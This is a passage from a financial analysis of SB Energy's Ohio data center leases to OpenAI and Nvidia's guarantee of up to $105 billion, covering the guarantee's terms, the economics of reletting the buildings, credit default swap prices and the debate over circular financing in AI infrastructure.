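A solvent outside guarantor solves more of the problem because the bankruptcy cap limits what SB Energy can claim from a bankrupt tenant, but not what it can claim from another company that has promised to pay. Nvidia has backed 4.25 IT-GW with a guarantee of up to $105 billion. SB Energy's capped claims against OpenAI for the same capacity would total about $28 billion if every lease had 18 years left and the rent were flat.

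### What SB Energy could pay on its own

SB Energy's existing business could not cover the payments on a large Ohio loan. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $177.1 million, nearly all from solar and battery projects, according to Quartr. Annual payments on the example loan for one average building would be more than four times that amount. Cape Fear Advisors found $2.0 million of data center revenue in the same nine months. This presumably came from something other than rent, because SB Energy had no data center in operation.

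SB Energy's revenue trend is less encouraging than its first share filing suggested. Revenue in the first half of the year was 66.4% higher than a year earlier, according to BNN Bloomberg's *SoftBank-backed SB Energy files for U.S. IPO as AI turbocharges infrastructure demand* (2026). Subtracting the half-year figure from the nine-month figure leaves about $38 million for the third quarter, less than half of the $81 million from a year earlier.

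SB Energy's reported losses are a poor guide to its cash. It lost $3.21 billion in the first half. Its shareholders' part of the nine-month loss was $1.9 billion, of which about $1.2 billion came from revaluing warrants and almost $600 million from paying staff in shares. Without these and similar items, the loss was $117 million. Debt constrains the company more. It now owes $4.6 billion, or about $2.5 billion after subtracting all its cash, and the example loan for a single Ohio building would be larger than the full $4.6 billion.

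SB Energy's risk warnings mostly concern OpenAI. International Business Times' *SoftBank's SB Energy Files for IPO* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it is "substantially dependent" on OpenAI, and that its near-term revenue, project financing and development plans are linked to OpenAI's performance under the leases. SB Energy also warned that long waits for power equipment and growing opposition to data centers could slow its growth, and that it might finish its projects late or not at all.

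In an early draft of the filing, SB Energy went further, writing that its ability to finance the Ohio campus depends heavily on Nvidia's guarantee, according to 李 in *软银旗下数据中心SB Energy为锁定OpenAI租户，授予估值55亿美元认股权证*, a Chinese account of The Wall Street Journal's report. This is the most direct evidence that OpenAI's promise to pay was not enough by itself. It comes from the borrower, though, and no lender has said so publicly.

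Nvidia's guarantee takes effect only as buildings open, so lenders still bear the risk that construction stalls. If it does, Nvidia will have no rent to guarantee, and OpenAI may be able to leave under the milestone clauses. Lenders care about such clauses. Among one group of recent data center bonds, only a Hut 8 project in Louisiana won an investment-grade rating, according to iTiger, a brokerage's news service. That project had a full lease guarantee from Alphabet, a construction contract with a capped price, and a tenant with no right to leave. The Ohio leases give OpenAI exit rights, and Nvidia's guarantee covers only part of what OpenAI owes. SB Energy will probably still need SoftBank's money or backing during construction, particularly while its public offering is on hold.

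### OpenAI's stake in its landlord

OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million in SB Energy in January. OpenAI expects to own a single-digit percentage of the company after the public offering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was also an early personal investor, according to International Business Times, so he may have had a financial interest on both sides of the leases.

The warrants, which SB Energy valued at $5.5 billion on 30 June, could be worth much more. The Next Web's *SB Energy gave OpenAI $5.5bn in warrants to sign a 20-year lease* correctly describes them as a payment from a landlord to its anchor tenant, but SB Energy issued them for the Texas lease, seven months before OpenAI signed the Ohio lease.

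OpenAI can't count the $5.5 billion as cash. One portion would become available when SB Energy prices its public offering, according to w.media, and others depend on SB Energy's market value reaching set levels afterward. The warrants' value has probably fallen as well. Adding a nine-month revaluation loss of $1.2 billion to the starting value of $3.6 billion suggests that they were worth about $4.8 billion at the end of September.

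The stake gives OpenAI a reason to keep paying, because a default would badly damage SB Energy's share price. But the incentive is small, since the warrants would cover less than four months' rent on the full campus even if they were worth $5.5 billion. They would also be nearly worthless as security for a lender, because SB Energy's shares would collapse in the same circumstances that left OpenAI unable to pay.

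### Whether another tenant would want the site

If OpenAI left, the lenders' best protection would be a new tenant. SB Energy could rent out an average building for about a third less than OpenAI's rent and still cover the example loan. At the price in Hut 8's lease from May, about $1.9 billion per IT-GW a year, the building would bring in roughly $880 million a year, enough to cover the loan. At half of OpenAI's rent, SB Energy would be about $180 million a year short on each building.

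Finding that tenant would be harder in Pike County than in a city. The owner of an empty office block can divide it among dozens of firms or convert it to another use. A smaller data center near a city can serve banks, hospitals and cloud companies that want their computers close to their users. The Ohio buildings average 472 megawatts each, so only a few large technology companies and AI labs could fill one, and they have little use except as data centers. Nvidia's exclusive right to supply the campus could reduce the number of possible tenants further if it outlasts OpenAI's tenancy, because some of those companies, including Google and Amazon, design their own AI chips.

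OpenAI would be most likely to default if demand for AI fell short of expectations or computing power became cheap, and other possible tenants would then be cutting back too. SB Energy might also have to fill many buildings at once. It already has one large site without a tenant, a planned 900-megawatt data center in Scurry County, Texas, although that is weak evidence about demand for a finished building.

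However, the regional shortage of grid capacity is a good reason to think another tenant would want the building. The uranium plant used a huge amount of power, and SB Energy says the transmission lines at the site have spare capacity partly because the plant closed. A company that took over a working building would get its power connection immediately. Huang argues on similar grounds that another cloud company or AI lab could take OpenAI's place. Burke (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI’s Ohio Data Center*, agrees that lenders know how to value land, buildings and grid connections over 30 years, but says the tenant is the hard part.

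Size may even be an advantage. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Musk wrote in late November that rents were rising for large connected blocks of computing power and falling for small amounts. His company is in the AI business, so he isn't a neutral observer, but his claim fits the view that a few very large users are driving demand.

The argument from scarce power is strongest for the first 800 megawatts, which need little new equipment. For the rest of the campus, a lender would have to believe that someone will build the gas plants, and that another company will want the space at a decent price if OpenAI doesn't.

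SB Energy has not asked lenders to take that chance on the first nine buildings and doesn't seem to plan to do so for the other eight. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI has to find another guarantor if Nvidia declines to back the remaining capacity.

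## What Nvidia guaranteed, and what it would pay if OpenAI defaulted

If OpenAI stopped paying for one of the first nine Ohio buildings, Nvidia would owe SB Energy the difference between an agreed minimum value and what SB Energy could recover from a new tenant or buyer. Nvidia's payments for all nine buildings can't exceed $105 billion and would probably be smaller. A rough estimate is $20 billion if new tenants paid rents like those of 2026, and $70 billion if rents had collapsed.

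Nvidia announced the terms on 17 August in a Form 8-K, which US-listed companies file after an important event. On 26 August Nvidia (2026) filed its quarterly report and attached the standard text of the guarantee, with most of the numbers and formulas blacked out. Under that text, the landlord agreed to sign the lease "if and only if" Nvidia signed the guarantee. This condition suggests that OpenAI's own promise was not enough for the landlord, and it is stronger evidence of that than SB Energy's draft share filing.

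### What the guarantee covers

Each of the nine construction phases has its own guarantee, which generally takes effect when the lease on that phase begins. Nvidia expects the first lease to begin in its fiscal year 2029, which is roughly calendar 2028, and the last in 2030. Its exposure in December 2026 is therefore close to zero and will grow as each lease begins.

Nvidia also doesn't have to cover any shortfall until a building meets the ready-for-service (RFS) conditions in the lease. If OpenAI failed before then, SB Energy would have to finish the building before it could collect. The two companies could instead agree to abandon the building, which would end the guarantee on it. The contract defines a "Pre-RFS Termination Payment", so a payment may be due for a building that never opens, but Nvidia withheld the details.

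Nvidia guaranteed part of OpenAI's lease and power payments and a minimum value for the site, according to both Nvidia and a report by Rooprai and Bautzer. The contract supports this account, because it could require Nvidia to make two kinds of payment to SB Energy. The Next Web disagrees in an article titled *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings*.

The larger payment would come from a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up the difference if an asset's owner relets or sells it for less than an agreed minimum. Universal Asset Owners' *UAO Daily Brief* (2026) quotes the 8-K, in which Nvidia promises to cover "any shortfall between the guaranteed minimum value of a lease" and what SB Energy recovers. Nvidia would also pay some of the bills due under the lease while it decides what to do with the building.

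Nvidia has not promised to pay OpenAI's rent every month until about 2050, and The Next Web is right to that extent. But the minimum value in the contract applies to a lease, and a data center is worth roughly what a tenant will pay for it, so Nvidia would owe more if market rents fell.

The $105 billion cap comes to $24.7 billion per IT-GW, or $11.7 billion for an average phase. The cap is less than half of the roughly $250 billion in an earlier proposal (Hong, 2026, *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*), but about a quarter more than SB Energy's budget for building the same capacity. The difference from SB Energy's budget makes sense because the minimum value also includes power and transmission costs.

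The cap is about half of the $206 billion in rent that OpenAI would pay on the nine buildings over 20 years. But rent due in the 2040s is worth much less than rent due on the first day. Discounted at 7.5% a year to the start of each lease, the full rent would be worth about $105 billion, which is close to the cap. Nvidia withheld the discount rate in the contract, so the match may be a coincidence.

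State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026), written before the contract was public, asked whether the cap applies before or after SB Energy's recoveries. The contract suggests it applies after, because the cap limits what Nvidia pays, which is mainly the shortfall left after those recoveries.

### From a missed payment to a bill for Nvidia

A missed rent payment does not immediately trigger the guarantee. The contract sets out these steps:

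1. SB Energy notifies Nvidia as well as OpenAI. Nvidia can pay the overdue amount on OpenAI's behalf, but it doesn't have to.
2. If no one pays in time, and SB Energy has the right to end the lease and intends to use it, SB Energy sends Nvidia a default notice. It can also send one if OpenAI's insolvency puts the lease in default and SB Energy intends to end it.
3. Nvidia gets a fixed period to check the claim. It has to pay certain costs during that time.
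4. Before the period ends, Nvidia chooses one of five options.

| Nvidia's choice | What happens to the building | What Nvidia owes |
|---|---|---|
| Take over the lease | Nvidia, or a company it names, becomes the tenant | The tenant's obligations, but no shortfall |
| Relet | SB Energy has to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to find a new tenant | Any shortfall after the new lease |
| Sell | SB Energy puts the building on the market | Any shortfall after the sale |
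| End the lease | SB Energy gets the building back | An amount on terms that Nvidia withheld |
| Wait | Nothing, for up to a year | Certain costs during the wait, then one of the above |

The Next Web says SB Energy must try to relet at the same price, then try to sell, before Nvidia pays. The published text does not contain that fixed order, although the withheld sections might. The published text gives Nvidia the choice, and SB Energy can also choose to relet. The practical result is similar, because Nvidia would normally want SB Energy to find a tenant or buyer before it paid a shortfall.

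Taking over a lease could cost Nvidia more than paying the shortfall. Rent on an average building with 18 years left would total about $20.7 billion, and Nvidia would presumably owe that as a tenant, outside the cap. Taking over the lease would make sense only if Nvidia needed the space or had a customer ready to take it. Nvidia has already signed about $20 billion of other data center leases that have not started yet, and it expects to pass them on to third parties.

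SB Energy must draw on OpenAI's security deposit and any debt reserve before it asks Nvidia to cover running costs. While it pursues Nvidia for a shortfall, it generally must also pursue insurance payments and OpenAI's parent company. Whatever it collects from insurance or the parent company reduces the maximum Nvidia can owe.

### What Nvidia would pay on one building

Suppose, as a hypothetical, that one phase has a guaranteed minimum value of $11 billion and OpenAI defaults soon after it opens. Nvidia has not published the real values, but $11 billion is close to a ninth of the cap. In simplified form:

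Nvidia's payment = guaranteed minimum value − amount recovered

| | Reletting recovers 80% | Reletting recovers 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed minimum value | $11.0 billion | $11.0 billion |
| Amount recovered | $8.8 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Nvidia's payment | $2.2 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Nvidia's payment if all nine phases went the same way | $19.8 billion | $69.3 billion |

If the contract valued a new 20-year lease by discounting its rent at 7.5% a year, the $8.8 billion recovery in the 80% case would require a new tenant paying about $860 million a year. That is three-quarters of OpenAI's average rent and slightly less than the $880 million the building would bring in at the price in Hut 8's May lease, so this case is an ordinary reletting at 2026 prices. The $3.3 billion recovery in the 30% case would mean a rent of about $320 million a year, which is well under half of Hut 8's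 price and would amount to a collapse in the market.

Nvidia is very unlikely to owe the full $105 billion. All nine leases would have to fail soon after the buildings opened, and SB Energy would have to recover almost nothing from nine finished data centers with power connections.

If Nvidia waited a full year and had to pay all the rent during that time, the interim bills for an average building would add $1.15 billion to its costs, less whatever the security deposit covered. Only some of these payments would count toward the cap.

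Lenders could be repaid in both cases. An $11 billion minimum value exceeds the $7.4 billion example loan on an average building. If reletting recovered only 30%, Nvidia's payment alone could repay the loan. If it recovered 80%, the new rent would cover the yearly loan payments of about $750 million, and SB Energy would also receive $2.2 billion from Nvidia. Once one of these nine buildings opens, its lender relies mostly on Nvidia's credit.

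Nvidia's credit is good. In June 2026 it borrowed $3 billion for 20 years at about 5.6% interest. SB Energy would have to pay a higher rate, because its lenders would still bear the construction risk and would have to follow the guarantee's procedures to collect.

### How the guarantee shrinks and ends

Nvidia expects the amount it could owe on each phase to fall over the 20 years as OpenAI pays its rent. The schedule is secret, and the speed of the decline matters to lenders. The minimum value might fall by the same amount every year, or slowly at first and faster later, like the balance of a mortgage. Applied to the $11 billion example, with a 7.5% rate for the mortgage version, the two patterns give:

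| Years after opening | Minimum value, even decline | Minimum value, mortgage-style decline | Balance of the example loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $11.0 billion | $11.0 billion | $7.4 billion |
| 5 | $8.3 billion | $9.5 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 10 | $5.5 billion | $7.4 billion | $5.1 billion |
| 15 | $2.8 billion | $4.4 billion | $3.0 billion |

Either pattern would protect the example loan for most of its term, though with the even decline, the minimum value would fall slightly below the loan balance near the end. Nvidia's total exposure should peak around 2030, when the ninth building opens and OpenAI has paid only a year or two of rent on the earlier ones.

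A guarantee can also end early, in any of these ways:

- OpenAI's leasing affiliate or its parent reaches a required credit rating.
- OpenAI supplies a guarantee, letter of credit or surety bond from an institution with a high enough rating.
- A replacement tenant, or a company backing it, has a high enough rating.
- OpenAI ends the lease in a way that the lease allows.
- OpenAI or Nvidia pays the shortfall in full.

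Nvidia did not disclose three other events that would end the guarantee. If OpenAI left because SB Energy had missed its construction milestones, for example, Nvidia would owe nothing, and that building's lenders would have neither a tenant nor a guarantor.

The credit rating is the most important of these exits. State of AI describes the guarantee as a substitute credit rating that lasts up to 20 years, and it can end once OpenAI has a good enough rating of its own. OpenAI's bankers are aiming for BBB-. If OpenAI gets that rating and it is high enough to end the guarantee, Nvidia could be released before the first building opens.

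The Next Web argues that Nvidia would then never have needed to write the guarantee. But SB Energy has to borrow before the buildings open, so the guarantee would already have helped it raise money. The bigger problem is that the contract ends automatically once OpenAI gets the rating, and nothing in the published text restores it if OpenAI is later downgraded. A lender in 2028 might therefore have Nvidia's backing for only a few months and then depend on OpenAI until the 2040s. Lenders have good reason to insist on a rating well above BBB-, or one that OpenAI has held for several years, and the blacked-out clause may require that.

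### What Nvidia gets for the risk

According to the quarterly report, in return for the guarantees, the buildings must exclusively use Nvidia's computing systems for at least 20 years from the start of each lease, with limited exceptions. This requirement could therefore also bind a later tenant. Burke regards this as the central trade, in which Nvidia takes on the tenant's credit risk and secures the site for its own products.

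Exclusivity could be worth a lot to Nvidia. In the quarter to July, Nvidia's gross profit was 75% of revenue. At that margin, one generation of systems for the nine buildings would bring in $112 billion to $150 billion of gross profit, which is more than the cap on the guarantee. But that overstates the value of exclusivity, since OpenAI would probably have bought many Nvidia chips without the guarantee.

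OpenAI and SB Energy also can't change a lease without Nvidia's written consent. If they did, Nvidia would not be liable for the new terms. This limits OpenAI's leverage if a building is late, because any rent cut on the first nine would need Nvidia's approval.

The contract also lets Nvidia enter the buildings to inspect, remove or sell equipment it owns there, and SB Energy gives up any claim to that equipment. The clause would allow Nvidia to rent systems to OpenAI, although it does not show that Nvidia plans to. If Nvidia did rent them out, it could at least get them back after a default.

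### OpenAI's promise to pay Nvidia back

OpenAI has agreed to "reimburse and indemnify NVIDIA for any and all amounts actually paid", according to the 8-K as quoted in State of AI. But State of AI points out that Nvidia pays only when OpenAI is insolvent or has failed to pay its rent, so OpenAI would owe Nvidia just when OpenAI is least able to pay. Nvidia writes in its risk warnings that it "may not recover amounts promptly or in full".

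The objection is correct about a bankruptcy that leaves OpenAI with few assets. But OpenAI could miss rent payments without being in that position.

OpenAI's promise to reimburse Nvidia is most valuable if OpenAI is solvent but no longer wants a building. Suppose rents have halved and OpenAI can find cheaper space elsewhere. It would gain little by leaving, because it would owe Nvidia whatever Nvidia paid. Without the promise, it might try to walk away and leave Nvidia with much of the loss.

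The form of the guarantee also shows that a parent company has guaranteed all of the leasing affiliate's obligations. Nvidia blacked out the parent's name, but it is presumably OpenAI Group PBC, the company Nvidia calls OpenAI in its report. OpenAI therefore couldn't avoid paying the rent by letting the affiliate fail, at least for the nine buildings that Nvidia is backing.

OpenAI might also miss payments temporarily because it had trouble raising money in a bad year. Nvidia could pay the overdue rent or choose to wait for up to a year, and then collect from OpenAI once it had raised money. For that year, Nvidia would in effect be lending OpenAI the rent.

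Nvidia might recover part of its payment even in a bankruptcy. If unsecured creditors received 40 cents on the dollar, Nvidia would get back about $3.1 billion of a $7.7 billion payment on one building. It would probably get less, because it has agreed to rank behind SB Energy's rights under the lease, and the legal cap on a landlord's claim might also limit Nvidia's. But once Nvidia has paid a shortfall in full, SB Energy has to give Nvidia anything it later collects from OpenAI's parent or from insurance.

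The promise makes a default less likely because OpenAI can't use the guarantee to escape a bad lease. It does much less to reduce Nvidia's loss if OpenAI runs out of money for good.

### Whether a new tenant would come

If OpenAI defaulted, the amount Nvidia would pay would depend mainly on reletting the site. In Nvidia's August essay, Huang argued that another cloud company, AI lab or large business could take it over, because many companies use Nvidia's systems and the software written for them. Huang has since resigned, and *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) covered the first earnings call after his departure. The guarantee binds Nvidia regardless of who runs the company.

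State of AI replies that a new tenant might not come forward after OpenAI had failed, because by then lenders would probably be more cautious and other labs might be cutting back. No one has ever had to find a new tenant for an AI campus of several gigawatts.

Which of them is right depends on why OpenAI fails. If it lost its customers to competitors, those competitors would need more computing power and would find the finished Ohio campus attractive. If customers everywhere were spending less on AI than the industry had planned, competitors would have spare capacity of their own. A general slump seems the more likely cause of a default this large, but it is far from the only possible one.

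#### What chip rental prices suggest

Rental prices in late 2026 supported Huang's argument. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the implied rental price of a B200, a recent Nvidia chip, at $9.52 an hour on 28 November, and that of the newer B300 at $10.85 after a fall that week. Nvidia's finance chief attributed rising rents to heavy use of AI, according to DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), a machine-written Chinese summary of the November earnings call. It also reports that B300 rents had risen by more than 60% since launch, and that customers were renewing multi-year rentals of the older Hopper chips at as much as twice the original price. The summary is a weak source, and Nvidia benefits if people believe its chips are scarce, but the direction it reports matches the November prices.

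A new tenant's costs can be compared with these prices. For the first nine buildings, Nvidia expects about 1.5 million chips per generation. If a tenant paid OpenAI's average rent, bought a new set of chips and kept every one of them busy, each would cost roughly this much to run for an hour:

| Cost | Per chip, per hour |
|---|---|
| Building rent | $0.78 |
| Electricity, at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour | $0.14 |
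| The chip and the equipment around it, over five years | $2.28 to $3.04 |
| Total | $3.20 to $3.96 |

The total leaves out staff, interest and cooling, and the Ohio buildings will hold newer chips than the B200. If customers used the chips only 60% of the time, the cost would rise to about $5.30 to $6.60 per hour sold. A company that could charge $9.52 an hour could still afford OpenAI's full rent.

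Published prices may be higher than what renters actually pay, though. In mid-October the H100, a Hopper chip from 2022, rented for $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). If the B200 figure were inflated by the same proportion, the real price would be about $7.40 an hour, which still leaves a margin.

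The same arithmetic also supports State of AI's objection, because rent is only about a fifth to a quarter of the tenant's cost. If the price of computing fell to $3.20 an hour, chips and electricity would take up between $2.42 and $3.18 of it, even with every chip in use, leaving 2 to 78 cents for rent. Once the current margin disappeared, a small further fall in computing prices could therefore eliminate most of the rent a new tenant would offer.

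Nvidia could prevent this in two ways that an ordinary guarantor could not. It could offer a new tenant a discount on its systems. An average Ohio building holds $17 billion to $22 billion of them, so a 10% discount would be worth $1.7 billion to $2.2 billion. At a gross margin of 75%, Nvidia would still make money on the sale. It could also relax its exclusivity for a tenant such as Google that wanted to install its own chips.

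#### Unsold equipment and Nvidia's own exposure

Nvidia's stock of finished goods fell from $8.8 billion in January 2026 to $6.9 billion in July. If demand were already weakening, that stock might have started to grow as equipment went unsold. Nvidia's sales in those six months were almost double those of a year earlier, and it reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the following quarter, up 103% from a year earlier.

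However, low inventory at Nvidia doesn't prove that every chip is in use, because Nvidia's accounts don't show servers that customers have bought but not yet installed or rented out. Customers owed Nvidia $63.1 billion in July, up from $38.5 billion in January. Some of that increase comes from higher sales, and Nvidia gives some large customers with investment-grade ratings up to a year to pay.

None of this evidence covers 2030, when a default would cost Nvidia the most. By then the industry will have added a lot of capacity, possibly including the other eight Ohio buildings. The late-2026 prices show that SB Energy could probably relet a finished building today, and that prices would have to fall far before reletting became difficult.

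If OpenAI defaulted during a general slump, Nvidia would have to pay SB Energy while its own sales were falling. At its present size, Nvidia could afford the $69 billion in the 30% example. In July it had $56.6 billion in cash and marketable debt securities, and its operations had brought in $74.4 billion in six months. But it had also committed $279 billion to suppliers for parts and manufacturing capacity, mostly over the next two and a half years.

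### What Nvidia has not disclosed

State of AI considers the schedule of guaranteed minimum values the most important missing information, because the $105 billion cap gives only the worst case. The schedule is still secret. In the published contract, Nvidia describes the information it removed as not material. Besides the schedule, the public still does not know:

- the exact formula for the shortfall, including the discount rate and how it values a new lease
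- the credit rating that would release Nvidia, and whether OpenAI would have to keep it for any length of time
- how long Nvidia has to check a default, and which bills it pays during that period or while it waits
- the detailed conditions for reletting, selling or ending a lease
- the terms of OpenAI's reimbursement promise, such as its deadline and whether OpenAI has pledged any property as security
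- the exceptions to Nvidia's exclusivity
- how large a guarantee Nvidia would offer on the remaining eight buildings if it used its option

The contract also defines SB Energy's own investment in the site and its annual return on that investment, but Nvidia blacked out the clauses that presumably use these definitions. The definitions may mean that what Nvidia owes depends partly on how much profit SB Energy has already made from a building, which would matter most for a default late in the lease.

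## How investors and analysts judged the guarantee

Nvidia's shares fell in July 2026 on reports that it might guarantee $250 billion for OpenAI's Ohio campus. They were close to a record high in August, when Nvidia signed a guarantee of up to $105 billion. These movements are weak evidence about whether OpenAI can pay its rent, because they mostly reflect Nvidia's own prospects. Even when investors were most worried, the price of insuring Nvidia's debt implied only a small chance that Nvidia would default.

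### From $250 billion to $105 billion

The Information first reported a possible guarantee on 9 June, in a story about the lease talks. Nvidia was expected to support both OpenAI's lease and SB Energy's financing, according to Dey's (2026) summary, *OpenAI weighs leasing Ohio data center with Nvidia backing, The Information reports*, which gave no amount.

The Wall Street Journal reported on Sunday 26 July that Nvidia was discussing a guarantee of roughly $250 billion for the lease and the construction debt (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*). Separate talks covered as much as $350 billion of financing for the chips. Nvidia's shares had fallen 4.5% by late the next morning, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal*.

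The price of credit default swaps on Nvidia's debt rose the same day. These swaps work like insurance, with the buyer paying a yearly fee and the seller covering the loss if the company defaults. Traders quote the fee in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia's $750bn AI deals push its credit default swaps to record* that Nvidia's five-year swaps reached a record 82 basis points. At that price, insuring $10 million of its bonds cost $82,000 a year.

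| Date in 2026 | News | Nvidia's shares | Five-year swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early July | Before the $250 billion report | | About 40 basis points |
| 27 July | First trading day after the report | Down 4.5% by late morning | Record 82 basis points |
| 10 August | Nvidia's plan to raise over $500 billion from outside investors | Down 2.9% | Eased in the following days |
| 14 August | Reported cut to less than $120 billion | | |
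| 17 August | Signed guarantee of up to $105 billion | Near a record, at about $225 | |
| 28 August | Two days after Nvidia published the contract | | About 83 basis points |

Nvidia reduced the guarantee because investors had raised concerns about its exposure, according to Reuters' *Nvidia scales back funding guarantee for Ohio OpenAI data center, WSJ reports* (2026). That report came out on a Friday evening and the companies announced the deal on Monday, so investors had almost no time to trade on the cut alone.

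The cut also benefited Nvidia's shareholders less than it seems. The Next Web's *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI* explains that Nvidia would back half of the project at first and decide about the rest later. If the July proposal covered all 8 IT-GW, it guaranteed about $31 billion per IT-GW, compared with $24.7 billion in the signed deal. On that assumption, about $117 billion of the $145 billion reduction came from covering fewer buildings, and only $28 billion from a lower guarantee on each one. If Nvidia used its option to back the other eight buildings at the same rate as in the signed deal, its total guarantee would rise to almost $200 billion. But it can now see how OpenAI is doing before it decides.

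State of AI argues, less flatteringly, that investors were calm in August because they had got used to the idea of $250 billion, so $105 billion came as a relief. That was still far more than the $3.5 billion maximum Nvidia had disclosed for all its earlier guarantees of partners' leases. This explanation is probably partly right, but by then investors also knew that the guarantee had a firm limit and that payments could not begin before 2028.

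The relief may not have lasted among people trading Nvidia's debt. The late-August figure in the table comes from a market blog post, *Nvidia is the lender because banks will not do it alone* (Mark, 2026), which is a weak source. If the figure is right, the swaps were back at July's record within two weeks of the signing, even though the guarantee was less than half the size.

### What the prices can and can't show

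A swap price implies a rough probability of default. Under the common assumption that bondholders would recover 40% of their money, 82 basis points corresponds to a default risk of about 1.4% a year, or 6.6% over five years. At 40 basis points, the five-year risk would be 3.3%. These estimates are probably too high, because sellers charge for bearing the risk as well as for expected losses.

The swaps cover the risk that Nvidia defaults. If OpenAI stopped paying rent and Nvidia covered the whole shortfall without missing a bond payment, the swaps would pay nothing. A five-year swap bought in July 2026 also expires in 2031, soon after the last of the nine guaranteed buildings should open.

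Nvidia's share price is also a poor measure of how investors judged the guarantee, because the guarantee is small relative to the company. With about 24.2 billion shares at $225 each, Nvidia was worth $5.4 trillion. Even if investors were sure Nvidia would lose $69 billion, the amount in the earlier example where reletting recovers only 30%, the loss would be 1.3% of that value. Investors could therefore become much more pessimistic about whether OpenAI will pay its rent, and the effect on Nvidia's shares could still be no larger than an ordinary day's move.

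Nvidia's 4.5% fall in July was too large for the guarantee alone to explain. Nvidia was worth around $5 trillion at the time, so the fall erased about $225 billion of its market value. That was 90% of the proposed guarantee, far more than investors could reasonably have expected Nvidia to lose on it. Including the $350 billion of chip financing lowers the proportion to 38%, which is still very high for loans and guarantees that nobody had signed. Investors were probably also lowering their estimates of Nvidia's future sales. If its largest customers can't buy chips without its help, demand may be weaker than it appeared.

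Other news was moving the same prices:

- Late on the Friday before, Nvidia had announced a plan with the Korean group SK that it valued at more than $500 billion.
- On the Monday itself, it announced an investment in Safe Superintelligence, an AI startup.
- Investors were worried about data center debt in general. Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026) reported that Oracle's swaps had reached 212 basis points as traders considered what cheap Chinese AI models would do to the profits from renting out computing power.
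- Swaps on Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Broadcom and SpaceX had also recently hit records, according to Hoffman (2026), in *AI labs flock to the Bank of Jensen*.

Oracle is a more useful comparison than Nvidia for judging OpenAI, because OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's contracted future revenue and Oracle has much less cash to absorb a loss. On the same assumptions, Oracle's swap price implied a default risk of about 16% over five years, more than twice Nvidia's. Some of that difference comes from Oracle's own heavy borrowing, so its swap price is still an indirect measure of OpenAI's risk.

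In November, Nvidia's leadership changes moved its share price so much that nobody could detect any effect of OpenAI's rent. Huang resigned on 12 November over a personal scandal with national security implications, and the board reinstated him on 23 November (Huamani and Madhani, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, 2026). The shares rose more than 30% that day (Inquisitr, *Nvidia restores Jensen Huang as president and CEO, shares jump 32.7%*, 2026), which added several times the full $105 billion cap to Nvidia's market value.

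### The dispute over circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier funds its own customer or guarantees the customer's obligations. Nvidia's guarantee helps pay for the Ohio buildings that OpenAI will fill with Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia will report its sales of those systems as revenue.

Critics object that a supplier can create the appearance of demand this way. The investor Michael Burry, who has bet against Nvidia's shares, described the July proposal as "around and around we go". The Next Web's *Nvidia calms its own credit market* cites Bloomberg's count of about $540 billion in deals between Nvidia and its customers in 2026, and adds that the International Monetary Fund and the Bank for International Settlements have both called the pattern a risk to the financial system. Burry also argues that chips lose value too quickly to support the loans made against them. That is a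 good objection to chip financing, but it applies less in Ohio, where the guarantee covers land, power and buildings.

Huang has called the charge of circularity "ridiculous". In the essay he published with the deal, he answered it directly: "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." He also argued that Nvidia was securing a scarce resource, just as it buys parts years before it needs them. Sites with enough power for several gigawatts of computing are hard to find, and Nvidia gets 20 years of exclusive supply at this one.

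By the definition above, the deal is circular. Huang's short answer doesn't change that, because he assumes that OpenAI will be able to pay, which is what the critics doubt. State of AI says everyone knew that OpenAI would pay the rent, and that the dispute was about whose credit made the lease possible. The contract shows that it was Nvidia's, since the landlord would sign only if Nvidia also signed.

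The argument from scarcity is stronger. Nvidia could have secured the site by leasing it directly, as it has done with some smaller sites, but it would then have owed all the rent. A guarantee gives it the same exclusivity with less risk. Nvidia may well have had a good commercial reason for the deal, which may also have supported demand for its chips.

Whether this does any harm depends on where OpenAI gets the rent. If OpenAI's revenue from customers covers it, Nvidia has helped a real customer buy sooner. But if OpenAI pays with money raised from its suppliers and their lenders, the sales could disappear as soon as that funding stops. Danni Hewson of the investment platform AJ Bell told Rooprai and Bautzer that some circularity was unavoidable in an industry with so few large companies, and that the real test was whether the investments earned a decent return.

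### What Nvidia stands to gain

Nvidia stands to make $112 billion to $150 billion in gross profit on each generation of systems in the first nine buildings. The table compares this with what Nvidia might have to pay if OpenAI defaulted on all nine leases soon after the buildings opened.

| Outcome after a default | Nvidia's payment | Share of one generation's gross profit |
|---|---|---|
| Reletting recovers 80% | $19.8 billion | 13% to 18% |
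| Reletting recovers 30% | $69.3 billion | 46% to 62% |
| Nvidia pays the full cap | $105 billion | 70% to 93% |

The last column also gives Nvidia's break-even point, before tax and running costs, as the share of the first generation's sales that would not have happened without the guarantee. In the 80% case, that share is 13% to 18%, which Nvidia seems likely to reach, given how much OpenAI needed its credit to get the site. In the 30% case, the share is about half, which is harder to believe because OpenAI would have put many of the same chips in other data centers.

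All of this assumes that OpenAI pays for the chips when it gets them. If Nvidia also lent OpenAI the money to buy them, as discussed in July, a default could cost Nvidia much of the sale price as well as what it owed under the guarantee. Such a loan would change Nvidia's risk more than the move from $250 billion to $105 billion did.

### Whether Nvidia could afford to pay

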